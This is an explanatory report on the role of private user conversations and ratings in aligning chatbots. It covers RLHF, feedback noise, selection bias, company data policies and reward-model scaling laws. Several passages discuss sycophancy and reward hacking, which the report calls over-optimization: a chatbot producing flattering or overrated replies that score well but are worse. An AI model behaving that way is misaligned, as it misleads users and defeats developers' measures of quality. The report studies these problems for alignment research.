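# How much private user conversations and feedback matter for aligning language models

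## What user interaction data is and how it enters alignment training

*User interaction data* is the record a company can keep of how people use its chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It includes prompts (the messages people type), the model's replies, ratings, follow-up messages, and edits that people keep or undo. Most of it is private to the company. Developers use it to align a model, which means training it to behave as somebody wants it to. A developer with few users has to rely on public datasets, paid annotators or the judgements of other models. How much it loses by that is not obvious, and depends on where the user data enters the training.

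### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, mostly from the internet. After this stage it writes fluently but is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because web pages that contain one question often contain others. *Post-training* is everything the developer does after that stage, including alignment training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Many later post-training recipes descend from this one.

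OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good replies to prompts. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate those replies on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Next, for 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked alternative replies to the same prompt. OpenAI used these rankings, a form of *preference data*, to train a *reward model*. This second model reads a prompt and a reply and returns a score, which is high if the contractors would probably have liked the reply. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote replies to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a training algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring kinds of replies more likely. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), although no human judged the replies in the last step.

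The contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a small InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to the full GPT-3 with 175 billion. These results measure how well paid judges thought the models followed instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. The customers who wrote the prompts did not judge the replies.

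### Turning choices into scores

The reward model has to get from "this reply is better than that one" to a number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, traces its roots to economics, philosophy and control theory as well as to AI research, and the usual formula for this step is indeed much older than language models. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952. If the reward model gives reply A the score $r_A$ and reply B the score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

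$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, so the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Now a person makes the choice. If the person picks A, training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the person picks B, training narrows it, and by a bigger step, because the size of the push is proportional to the probability that the model had given to the rejected reply (27% in the one case, 73% in the other). Over many thousands of comparisons the scores come to match the choices.

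Only the gap between the two scores matters. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, so a score can rank replies to one prompt without showing that any of them is good. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert writes that the chosen reply is often just the less bad of the two, and that a model can still learn from the pair.

The gap between scores also hides disagreement between people. If 73 people in 100 prefer A, the scores settle about one point apart, and RLHF then pushes the model towards A for everybody, including the other 27. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists the conditions under which a single score can represent someone's preferences and says that essentially none of them hold in RLHF. Preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the choice is framed, can be circular, and have several dimensions that the score reduces to one. Developers use the formula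 anyway, and InstructGPT suggests that it is good enough to be useful. But 40 contractors working from shared instructions probably disagree less than millions of users do, so reducing preferences to a single score may do more harm when the ratings come from users.

### What one logged conversation holds

A tenant might ask a chatbot for a letter to the landlord about a broken boiler and get a full page. The tenant replies that the letter is too long and should not threaten a lawsuit, gets a shorter one, presses the thumbs-up button and leaves.

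The opening request is a real prompt: something a person wanted, in the words that person chose.

The thumbs-up and Meta's heart reactions are *explicit feedback*, judgements that users give on purpose. A lone thumbs-up does not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, which needs two replies to the same prompt, though other training methods can learn from single ratings. To get pairs, companies sometimes show a user two replies side by side and ask which is better. Lambert reproduces one such choice from an early version of ChatGPT in which the two replies had nearly the same content, so either choice would have carried little information. Some companies train on the clicks, and others use them only to decide which of two models is doing better.

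The tenant's complaint about length and lawsuits is *implicit feedback*, a message written to the chatbot from which someone else has to infer a judgement. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for such messages in WildChat, a public dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 collected with users' consent. The study used GPT-4 to classify users' messages against a list of signs of satisfaction (thanks, praise) and dissatisfaction (requests to revise, corrections of fact). Of 148,715 conversations with more than one turn, about 12.8% contained a signal of either kind. Complaints were more than three times as common as praise, with 27,711 messages against 8,186. GPT-4 agreed with human readers fairly well on satisfaction (0.69) and only moderately on dissatisfaction (0.50), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human readers agreed with one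 another about as well.

Implicit feedback is sparse and somewhat unclear, but users who complain usually say what was wrong, which a thumbs-down doesn't show. A complaint rarely includes a better reply, so Shi and colleagues had a model summarise what the user seemed to want and then write a reply to match. The preferred reply in each resulting pair therefore comes from a model, even though the judgement began with a user.

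Finally, the two letters themselves are *on-policy data* if the developer is now training the same version of the model that wrote them. This matters because models write differently, and a reward model that has only seen another model's replies may score this one's inaccurately. Lambert calls the need for on-policy data one of the two main difficulties in collecting preferences, but notes that the published evidence for it is thin and that practitioners use the term loosely, for data from the current family of models. A company's own logs normally meet this looser standard, unlike old public logs of another developer's chatbot. Paid annotators can also provide on-policy data if the developer lets them judge replies from its latest model, so a developer doesn't need users just to get on-policy replies.

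### Prompts and judgements are separate goods

Logs of user interactions contain both prompts and judgements of the model's responses. Developers could get either from other sources, and much of the evidence on user data concerns only one of them.

Prompts show what people ask for and in what proportions. In the set that Ouyang and colleagues used for the reward model, customers asked for a piece of writing in 45.6% of their prompts and for ideas in another 11.2%. They asked the model to classify something in only 3.5% and to answer a question about a supplied text in 2.6%. Academic datasets of the time leaned heavily towards tasks with short answers that are easy to mark. When the same team trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large compilations of academic tasks, the resulting models won only 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons against a baseline trained by supervised fine-tuning on OpenAI's own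 data. InstructGPT won 73.4% against the same baseline.

The difference cannot all be credited to real prompts. The test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, which favours a model trained on customer prompts, and InstructGPT had RLHF while the other two models did not. Comparing those two with the baseline is cleaner, because all three had supervised training only. But the replies differed as well as the prompts, since the baseline was trained on answers that contractors had written for the purpose. The result therefore supports using real prompts together with carefully written answers to train models to follow instructions.

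OpenAI's contractors had to make up prompts for the very first InstructGPT models, because people seldom typed instructions into the ordinary GPT-3. They based some of them on the uses that customers had described when applying for access. Useful prompts arrived in quantity only after people had a model that could follow instructions. Developers still pay for prompts, though a company with a popular chatbot gets them as a by-product. According to Lambert, writing prompts is now one of the main things for which post-training teams use human workers, since the prompts determine the range of topics on which a model trains.

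When judging a reply, the tenant knows things that no annotator can, such as how the landlord takes criticism and what the letter was for. But the tenant probably cannot tell whether the letter states housing law correctly, while an annotator with time and instructions can look it up. The tenant is also an interested party, which creates a risk of *sycophancy*, where a model agrees with or flatters users at the expense of truth or of their interests. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the replies at all. Much of the appeal of user feedback rests on the assumption that they should.

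### What a developer without users can turn to

Paid annotators are the oldest substitute for user data. They can follow a detailed policy and judge the newest model, but they are expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with data delivered weekly over six weeks, as small, and expects the buyer to discard much of the early batches.

Public logs such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M provide real user prompts for free. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from the website behind Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote for one. But the replies in these logs come from models that are now old, and the people who try a free research site may not resemble those who use a commercial chatbot at work or at home.

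In *synthetic preference data*, a model replaces the human judge and often writes the prompts as well. UltraFeedback, a widely used example, contains about 61,000 conversations judged by GPT-4. A developer can also give the judging model written principles to apply. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* quotes one from the "constitution" that guides the training of Claude: "Please choose the response that is most respectful of everyone's privacy". Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, the developer can treat the correct reply as the preferred one.

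Developers mix all of these. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the public internet, partners' data, and material from users, trainers and researchers as the company's main sources, and describes synthetic data as playing a growing part. Nobody outside the companies knows the proportions. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an explanation of how the developers collected it.

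### What companies hold and may use

Companies' private stores of user interaction data could be enormous. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported a total of 1.2 billion weekly users. If one in a thousand gave one usable rating a week, OpenAI would collect 1.2 million ratings weekly, about 36 times the number of prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model set.

How a company may use the user data it stores depends on the type of account. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* set out the terms for consumers. Anthropic has another page with the same title for commercial customers, and Google has a separate page for organisations that use Workspace, its office software.

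| Company | Personal accounts | Business accounts | What a thumbs rating changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training on by default; users can turn it off | Off by default; organisations can opt in | On a personal account, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation even if the user has opted out |
| Anthropic | Training if the user allows it | Off by default | Anthropic may train on the entire conversation, on personal and business accounts |
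| Google | Training while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Off unless the customer gives permission | With the setting off, a personal user's feedback releases up to the last 24 hours of chats; Google does not train the models behind Workspace's AI services on feedback |

Some exceptions matter for alignment. Anthropic may train its safeguards team's misuse-detection models on conversations that its systems flag for safety review, whatever the user's setting. OpenAI may do something similar with sessions in its trusted-access programme for sensitive cybersecurity work. The companies do not train general models on conversations in private modes (temporary chats at OpenAI and Google, incognito chats at Anthropic).

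Some of these terms are also recent. Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats in August 2025, and it stores the chats for five years if they agree (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). Any comparison between Claude and its rivals has to account for that date.

The stored conversations lean towards personal use, because data from companies, schools and programmers who build on the models is not used for training by default. The rated conversations are more selective still, because they come from people who felt strongly enough to press a button, including some who had otherwise refused to share anything.

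OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. That statement leaves open how the training uses the conversations. It could mean imitating good replies, collecting prompts, learning from ratings, or all of these, and the method affects whether any improvement comes from the users' own judgement.

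### Private prompts with paid judges

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation based on leaked documents and real prompts, describes how OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' messages, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review, and Google tells Gemini users that reviewers assess a subset of chats for low-quality, inaccurate or harmful replies and suggest better ones.

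This is the InstructGPT design on a larger scale, with users supplying the prompts and paid workers supplying the judgement. According to Cox, the internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human-like. A satisfied user might never report these faults, and might even reward them with a thumbs-up. If ChatGPT improves in these respects, its private data has helped through the prompts and the replies they drew out, rather than through users' ratings. A rival could hire similar contractors but could not easily buy the same stream of conversations for them to read. How much worse off it would be with WildChat or invented prompts is an open question, and Project Lily alone is not enough to answer it.

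### What "aligned" means, and what a fair test would compare

The contractors' instructions also show that "better aligned" can mean several things. A model may please its users, so they rate it highly and come back. It may follow instructions well, as judged by someone competent to check the work. Or it may behave as its developer's stated principles require, for instance by protecting the privacy of a third person whom the user wants to expose. Often one reply does all three, but when the tenant asks whether a weak legal claim is strong, the pleasing reply and the accurate one differ. User feedback bears most directly on pleasing users, and it can conflict with a developer's principles. When Shi and colleagues had models write replies to suit users' wishes, they had to add an instruction that the reply should be safe, because some users wanted harmful content.

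A fair test would train four copies of the same model by the same method, changing only the data. The first would train on private prompts with the users' own judgements, the second on the same private prompts with paid judgements, the third on public prompts with paid judgements, and the fourth on public prompts with a model's judgements. Comparing the first two copies would show the value of the users' judgement, and comparing the second and third would show the value of the private prompts. The replies would have to be equally on-policy for all four copies. Researchers would need to run the test once with equal numbers of examples and once with equal spending, since a user's rating costs almost nothing and an expert's may be expensive. They would also need to score every copy on all three targets, using fresh prompts and judges who had no part in the training, because a model trained on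 one group's ratings has an advantage when the same group judges it.

Outsiders cannot run this test without access to a private store of user data, so they have to rely on theory and on studies that change one or more of these things.

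## What theory says about the value of more user feedback

User ratings are nearly free, so the owner of a popular chatbot can collect far more ratings from users than it could buy from annotators. But users have no instructions and no reason to be careful. Whether many poor ratings can replace a few good ones depends on the kind of errors users make.

### Careless labels

Suppose a label (a click choosing one of two replies) matches a careful judge's verdict with probability $q$. Choosing at random gives $q = 0.5$. Assume that $q$ is 0.6 for users and 0.8 for paid annotators.

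Of 100 user labels, about 60 point the right way and 40 the wrong way, a lead of 20. Of 100 annotator labels the lead is 60. The lead per label is $2q-1$. Luck also moves the count, but the effect of luck grows only with the square root of the number of labels. If the lead per label is a third as large, it takes nine times as many labels for the lead to stand out equally well from luck. The worth of a label is therefore roughly proportional to

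$$(2q-1)^2$$

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied websites that pay anonymous workers small sums to answer simple questions. They proved that the number of answers needed per question to reach a given reliability is inversely proportional to the average of $(2q-1)^2$ over the workers, where $q$ is the probability that a worker answers correctly. If users label correctly 60% of the time and annotators 80%, this quantity is 0.04 for users and 0.36 for annotators, so about nine user labels equal one annotator label.

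The ratio of nine users to one annotator is a rule of thumb. If nine such users vote on one pair of replies, the majority is right only 73% of the time, and it takes 17 votes to match a single annotator. The ratio falls to nine when the replies are so close in quality that careful judges would split almost evenly.

The figure for annotators is realistic. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 73% agreement between annotators on general instructions, which implies a $q$ of about 0.84 if annotators err independently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, puts most annotation noise at 5% to 20%, or a $q$ of 0.8 to 0.95. The figure for users is a guess, and small changes in it have a large effect. At 0.55, it takes 36 user labels to equal one from an annotator, and at 0.51 it takes 900.

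The value of user feedback is hard to measure because doing so requires a careful judge. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared replies that a model had revised with and without seeing the user's feedback, including synthetic cases where they knew what the fault was. Revisions made with the feedback fixed the fault significantly more often, but LLM judges (language models used to pick the better reply) frequently preferred the version that had not fixed it. A study that checks users against such a judge may therefore attribute the judge's mistakes to users.

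Small gains in a reward model's accuracy can be valuable when accuracy is near 50%, the level of random guessing. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 online workers as they read chatbot replies. Adding these signals to a reward model raised its accuracy from 55% to 64%, making its margin above chance 2.8 times as large. The paper reports that the improvement in eight models' replies after training also nearly tripled. The formula predicts a change in this direction, but the close match in size may be luck in so small a study.

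Random mistakes also do limited damage when labels are plentiful. Shen and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected replies in 30% of the pairs in four public datasets, and their reward models still reached between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The swaps made the models less confident, moving predicted probabilities towards 50%, but seldom reversed the ranking.

The previous section's guess was that ChatGPT gets 1.2 million usable ratings a week. If each rating were a comparison, and nine were worth one annotator label, they would be worth about 133,000 annotator labels a week. If carelessness were the only problem, a large company could make up for it by collecting enough ratings.

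The calculation rests on assumptions that fit chatbot use poorly. Users' mistakes must be independent, so that one user's mistake does not make another's more likely. Karger and colleagues also assume that all questions are equally hard, which *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016) relaxes by giving each question its own difficulty. They also assume that several people answer the same question, but only the tenant rates the letter about the boiler. A reward model can only average ratings across cases it treats as similar, such as other people's complaints to landlords. If it groups the wrong cases together, the extra labels help less.

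### Errors that volume does not remove

A $q$ of 0.4 also gives $(2q-1)^2 = 0.04$, because squaring removes the sign. Suppose the tenant's legal claim is weak, and six users in ten would prefer a reply that calls it strong. A reward model trained on ten votes might score either reply higher, but one trained on a million would almost certainly favor the inaccurate reply.

Karger and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that workers are right more often than not. They say the assumption can be justified by defining the right answer as whatever most of the crowd believes. For chatbots, this definition would make "better aligned" mean "more pleasing to users". Anyone who wants the model to be accurate, or to follow its developer's principles, needs a standard independent of the ratings.

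Developers can correct for a known bias. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives a training method for labels whose chance of being wrong depends on the case, and proves that with enough data the method produces the same model as clean labels would. The proof requires a correct description of how people go wrong. To apply the method to flattery, a developer would have to know which replies flatter and how strongly users favour them, which it could not learn from users' clicks alone.

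Another bias comes from who presses the button. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of an average taken over the people who happened to answer:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $f$ is the share of the population that answered, $\sigma$ is how much people's answers vary, and $\rho$ is the correlation between answering and what the answer is. Meng estimated from a survey on the 2016 US election that $\rho$ was only −0.005 for Trump voters, who were very slightly less likely to report their choice. Even so, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's vote share no better than a random sample of about 400. The error depends on the share of people who answer rather than the number, so if a chatbot doubles its users and the same share of them rate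 replies for the same reasons, the error stays the same.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated biased thumbs ratings in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. They took replies that GPT-4 had already scored, 62.5% of them as satisfactory, and made dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to react as satisfied ones, with rates that differed by topic. Only 26% of the resulting ratings were positive. Reweighting the topics to their true share of use raised the estimate to 36%. For each topic, the developer sees how many people rated and how many were pleased, but these two numbers can't determine three unknowns: the quality of the replies, how often pleased users react, and how often displeased users react. More ratings make the two numbers more precise but don't supply the missing information. Adding rough outside knowledge of how often people react raised the estimate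 to 55%, with a wide margin of error.

Feedback can give the wrong average rating and still be useful for alignment training, which depends on ranking replies to the same prompt. If displeased users are ten times as likely to react, whichever reply they got, every reply looks worse but the ranking stays the same. The ranking changes when users are more likely to react to some kinds of fault than others. For example, a tenant who asks a chatbot for a letter sees at once that it is too long but may never find out that it misstates the law. Training on these ratings would then teach the chatbot to remove the faults users can see rather than the ones they miss.

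Implicit feedback is also hard to interpret because users who don't react to a reply may still have liked it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use the example of copying a reply. People often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy part of a friendly chat, even one they enjoyed. A reward model that treats every uncopied reply as bad will therefore underrate conversation in general. Their method estimates the probability that the user liked a reply and the probability that a user who liked it would have acted on that, and it removes the bias if both estimates are right. Wang and colleagues tested it on public ratings with simulated copying, so how well it works for real users is unknown.

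Meng advises giving small, high-quality datasets far more weight than their size suggests. With a few thousand carefully checked replies, a chatbot company might be able to tell whether training on millions of clicks is making its model worse.

### The reply the user never saw

Even when a user rates fairly and attentively, a thumbs-up doesn't show how the response compares with alternatives. If the tenant likes a letter, it was good enough for the tenant, but a shorter draft might have been much better or much worse.

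Pooling many ratings recovers part of the missing comparison. A developer could check whether short letters get more thumbs-up than long ones across thousands of similar requests. This works only if the chatbot writes both kinds, for reasons unrelated to what the user wanted. If it always writes a full page, adding more users won't produce any ratings of half-page letters.

*Is knowledge power?*, by the economists Hagiu and Wright, gives an older example. The start-up x.ai built an assistant that arranged meetings by email. Its founder, Dennis Mortensen, argued that Google's enormous store of emails was no threat because it could not be used to answer the question "what if the agent said this, what would the human then say". Answering it required sending the message and seeing the reply.

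When a user complains and the chatbot tries again, the log contains two replies, but the chatbot wrote the second after seeing the complaint. If the user prefers the second reply, that may only mean that the chatbot can follow a correction.

A side-by-side choice supplies the missing comparison properly, because one person judges two replies to the same prompt at the same time. It also takes more effort, since a user who asked for one letter has to read two. Some users will pick either one just to dismiss the question.

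### Finding the attentive users

Employers catch careless annotators by planting questions with known answers or by asking the same question twice. Neither method works on users, because they write their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, instead propose showing users two replies from models of different strength, so that a user's choices over time reveal whether that user is reading the replies.

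Each user gets an attentiveness score $\eta$ between 0 and 1. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's reply in a share $\mu$ of cases, the model predicts that a given user picks it with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

A user with $\eta = 0$ chooses at random, and one with $\eta = 1$ chooses as careful people do. In one of Cai and Li's pairings $\mu$ was 0.74, so over 50 comparisons a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model about 37 times, and a user choosing at random would pick it about 25 times.

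The company sees the users' choices but not their scores or the proportion who pay attention. Cai and Li estimate both with *expectation-maximization*, a standard method that alternates between two steps. In the simplest case, every user is either attentive or a coin-tosser, and the method starts with a guess that half are attentive. The first step uses that guess to calculate the probability that each user is attentive. An attentive user is 50 times as likely as a coin-tosser to choose the stronger model 35 times out of 50, so someone who did so has a 98% probability of being attentive. For someone who chose it 30 times, the probability is 21%. The second step averages these probabilities over all users and replaces the initial guess with the average. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing, and the company then drops the users with the lowest scores.

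One obstacle is that a user's choices can have more than one explanation. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with $\mu$ at 0.6, or mostly guessing with $\mu$ at 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that $\mu$ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest that experts could estimate it from a few tens of comparisons.

They tested the method on 400 simulated users making 50 choices each. A reward model generated the attentive choices, and careless choices were random. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Keeping the most attentive 80% of users raised the win rate against the untrained model in all four main comparisons, from 63% to 67%, 58% to 64%, 67% to 73% and 67% to 68%. When both replies came from the same model, so that $\mu$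 was 0.5, filtering did not improve the win rate, although a filter that used the users' true scores would have raised it from 59% to 67%.

These simulated users were more accurate than many paid annotators. In the four main comparisons, their labels matched the reward model's about 88% or 91% of the time on average. Real users could be much less accurate, which would leave more to gain from filtering but fewer good labels to keep. To use the method with real users, the company would also have to show them replies from a model it knows is weaker.

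More importantly, the filter targets only random clicks, but it may drop a thoughtful user who prefers the weaker model's plain style, because it can't distinguish that user from a careless one. If attentive users share a taste for flattery, the filter leaves that preference in the data. It can therefore help a model please its users, but it doesn't show whether pleasing them makes the model more accurate or more faithful to its developer's principles.

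### Users, data and better products

The number of ratings a company gets depends on how many people use its product, which is the basis of a well-known argument about competition. According to *Contested Ground* (2025), having more users gave internet platforms of the Web 2.0 era better data, which improved their service and made the leader hard to displace, even for a rival with a better product.

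In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) turned the argument into a mathematical model of an established firm and a new one. A product is worth $s + f(N)$ to a customer, where $s$ is its value without any customer data, $N$ is the number of customers the firm has learned from, and $f$ is the learning curve. For a chatbot, $s$ would include everything the developer gets from internet text, computing power, annotators and synthetic data.

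If both firms learn at the same rate, winning customers now makes it easier to win more later, and the leader stays ahead. But the new firm can overtake the leader if its $s$ is high enough, or if it can eventually get more out of data than its rival. In the second case, it is worth selling cheaply now to win customers. The leader's advantage also depends on the shape of $f$. Once both firms have enough data for it to be useful, that advantage shrinks as they approach the point where more data stops helping.

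Statistical theory gives reason to expect the benefit of more feedback to level off. In a simplified setting where the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features of a reply, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that the squared error of the learned reward falls in proportion to $d/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. In that setting, going from 10,000 comparisons to 20,000 removes a hundred times as much squared error as going from one million to two million. Measurements are needed to determine how soon real reward models level off.

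Hagiu and Wright point out in *Is knowledge power?* that the last gains in accuracy can be the most valuable, as with a car's collision warnings. Something similar could be true of chatbots. A few thousand ratings may teach a model how long a letter should be, while a rare question about two medicines may appear only in a very large log. But the user who asks that question is probably a poor judge of the answer, so the question would be more valuable than the user's rating.

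Substitutes for a company's own user data also weaken the feedback loop. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, counts thumbs buttons and side-by-side choices among the ways chatbot companies strengthen their feedback loops, but expects public datasets and open models to make an unassailable lead harder to build, except where a firm has unique customer data, which is rare. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* goes further, arguing that open and commercial data markets already keep data from being a barrier to entry in generative AI.

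Radsch (2026) disagrees in *Layered Data Layered Power*, using Google's illegal search monopoly as the main case. Radsch argues that a firm's market power comes increasingly from controlling how future data is generated and who can access it, and less from the data it already has. This is a good objection to treating old public logs as a full substitute for new user feedback, because they contain no reactions to next month's model. The objection is weaker against using paid annotators, who can judge new models too. Evidence is thin on both sides. ICLE, a law and economics think tank sceptical of data barriers, notes that there are few economic studies of these data loops and little empirical support for them.

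Hagiu and Wright also distinguish learning that improves the product for everyone from learning that improves it only for the person who supplied the data. A chatbot that remembers that a user likes short letters becomes harder for that user to leave, but no better for a new customer. Only learning that improves the product for everyone could make the shared model better aligned.

### Predictions

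If users' mistakes are mostly random, training on more of their feedback should keep improving both a model's accuracy and its approval among users, and filtering out careless users should help with both. If the mistakes are mostly systematic, users should like each new version more while its accuracy or its adherence to the developer's principles stalls or gets worse, and adding more of the same feedback would widen the gap.

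If the missing comparison matters much, side-by-side choices should teach a model more than an equal number of single thumbs ratings.

The economic argument predicts that developers with hundreds of millions of users will pull ahead of those with few, and that their lead will grow. But if annotators, public logs and synthetic data are good substitutes for private user data, developers with few users should keep up on common requests. They should fall behind, if at all, on rare requests and on anything that depends on reactions only the user can supply.

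## How reward models improve with more, or better chosen, preference data

RLHF encourages whatever the reward model scores highly, including bad replies that it overrates. The longer training continues, the more of these replies the chatbot learns to produce. The score then keeps rising while the replies stop improving or get worse, a form of *reward hacking* called over-optimization. More preference data should make the reward model overrate fewer bad replies, but by how much?

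### Over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed ratings for far more replies than they could pay people to judge, so they used the six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized a language model against each one, and used the gold model to check whether the replies had actually improved.

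To measure how far the optimization had moved the language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the new model gives every reply the same probability as the old one did, and grows as the two come apart. If $d$ is its square root, the true gain from reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

There is a simpler way to optimize, called best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ replies and the reward model picks one. There the gain followed

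$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ is the rate at which quality improves at first, and $\beta$ is the rate at which the reward model's mistakes reduce that improvement. For best-of-$n$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, quality rises until $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 replies, and the gain there is 1.25. Beyond that point, picking from more replies makes the chosen one worse. Halving $\beta$ would double both the peak gain and the $d$ at which it occurs.

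With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons raised the true gain and reduced over-optimization. Training on a set four times as large helped substantially, but training four times on the same set added nothing. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula linking $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the amount of data.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, when GPT-4's judgments are used as the measure of true quality.

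### How quickly the gains shrink

The missing formula came four years later. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat alignment as a problem of picking the best item from a random collection. Suppose the quality of possible replies follows a bell curve. The best of 10 random replies is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 100 is 2.5 better, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 better. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ replies, and nobody can learn from it which of the other replies are good. So the gain can't exceed what comes from picking the best of those $2M$, or rather of the share $p$ of them that would make sense as answers to the prompt in hand. Aouad and colleagues prove that

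$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Allowing a larger $K$ than the data can support only invites over-optimization.

The experiment again used a gold reward model, this time with 70 billion parameters, and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons it had labeled. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, and a straight line for 57.1%. A plain logarithm accounted for 99.0%, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than the fact that it flattens. The curve kept its general shape when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

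If the curve continues beyond 300,000 comparisons, it gives a rough idea of what a huge store of user ratings would add. Going from one million comparisons to ten million would bring about 92% as much improvement as going from 100,000 to one million, but would take ten times as many extra labels. Suppose ChatGPT collects 1.2 million ratings a week, as guessed earlier, and each is a comparison as good as the simulated ones. The ratings from week 52 would then add about a fortieth as much as those from week 2. Measured from a starting point of 600 comparisons, a rival with only 300,000 would get about 60% of the improvement that OpenAI got from the full year, even though OpenAI would have 200 times as much data.

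The simulated rater made either no mistakes or random ones, so the calculation leaves out users' shared biases, which more labels would only reinforce.

Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the apparent benefit of more labels may therefore come from having more prompts.

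### More prompts or more labels

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested whether reward models improve more with additional questions or with additional solutions per question, though only for mathematics. They had 11,000 questions and up to 40 solutions to each. For a dataset of a given size, having more questions helped more than having more solutions to each, and performance rose almost in a straight line as they added questions.

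Reinforcement learning on more than 200,000 prompts steadily raised the reward of GLM4-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, but its scores on mathematics and programming tests rose quickly at first and then hardly changed. Larger models also gained less. With the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter model to 1.9% for one with 200 billion.

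These results make sense if the reward model is the bottleneck. Once that model stops changing, more prompts only give the chatbot more practice at scoring well on it, even where its scores are wrong. More prompts can also lower performance. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance dropped noticeably when the share of newly collected prompts rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, apparently because good prompts were scarce.

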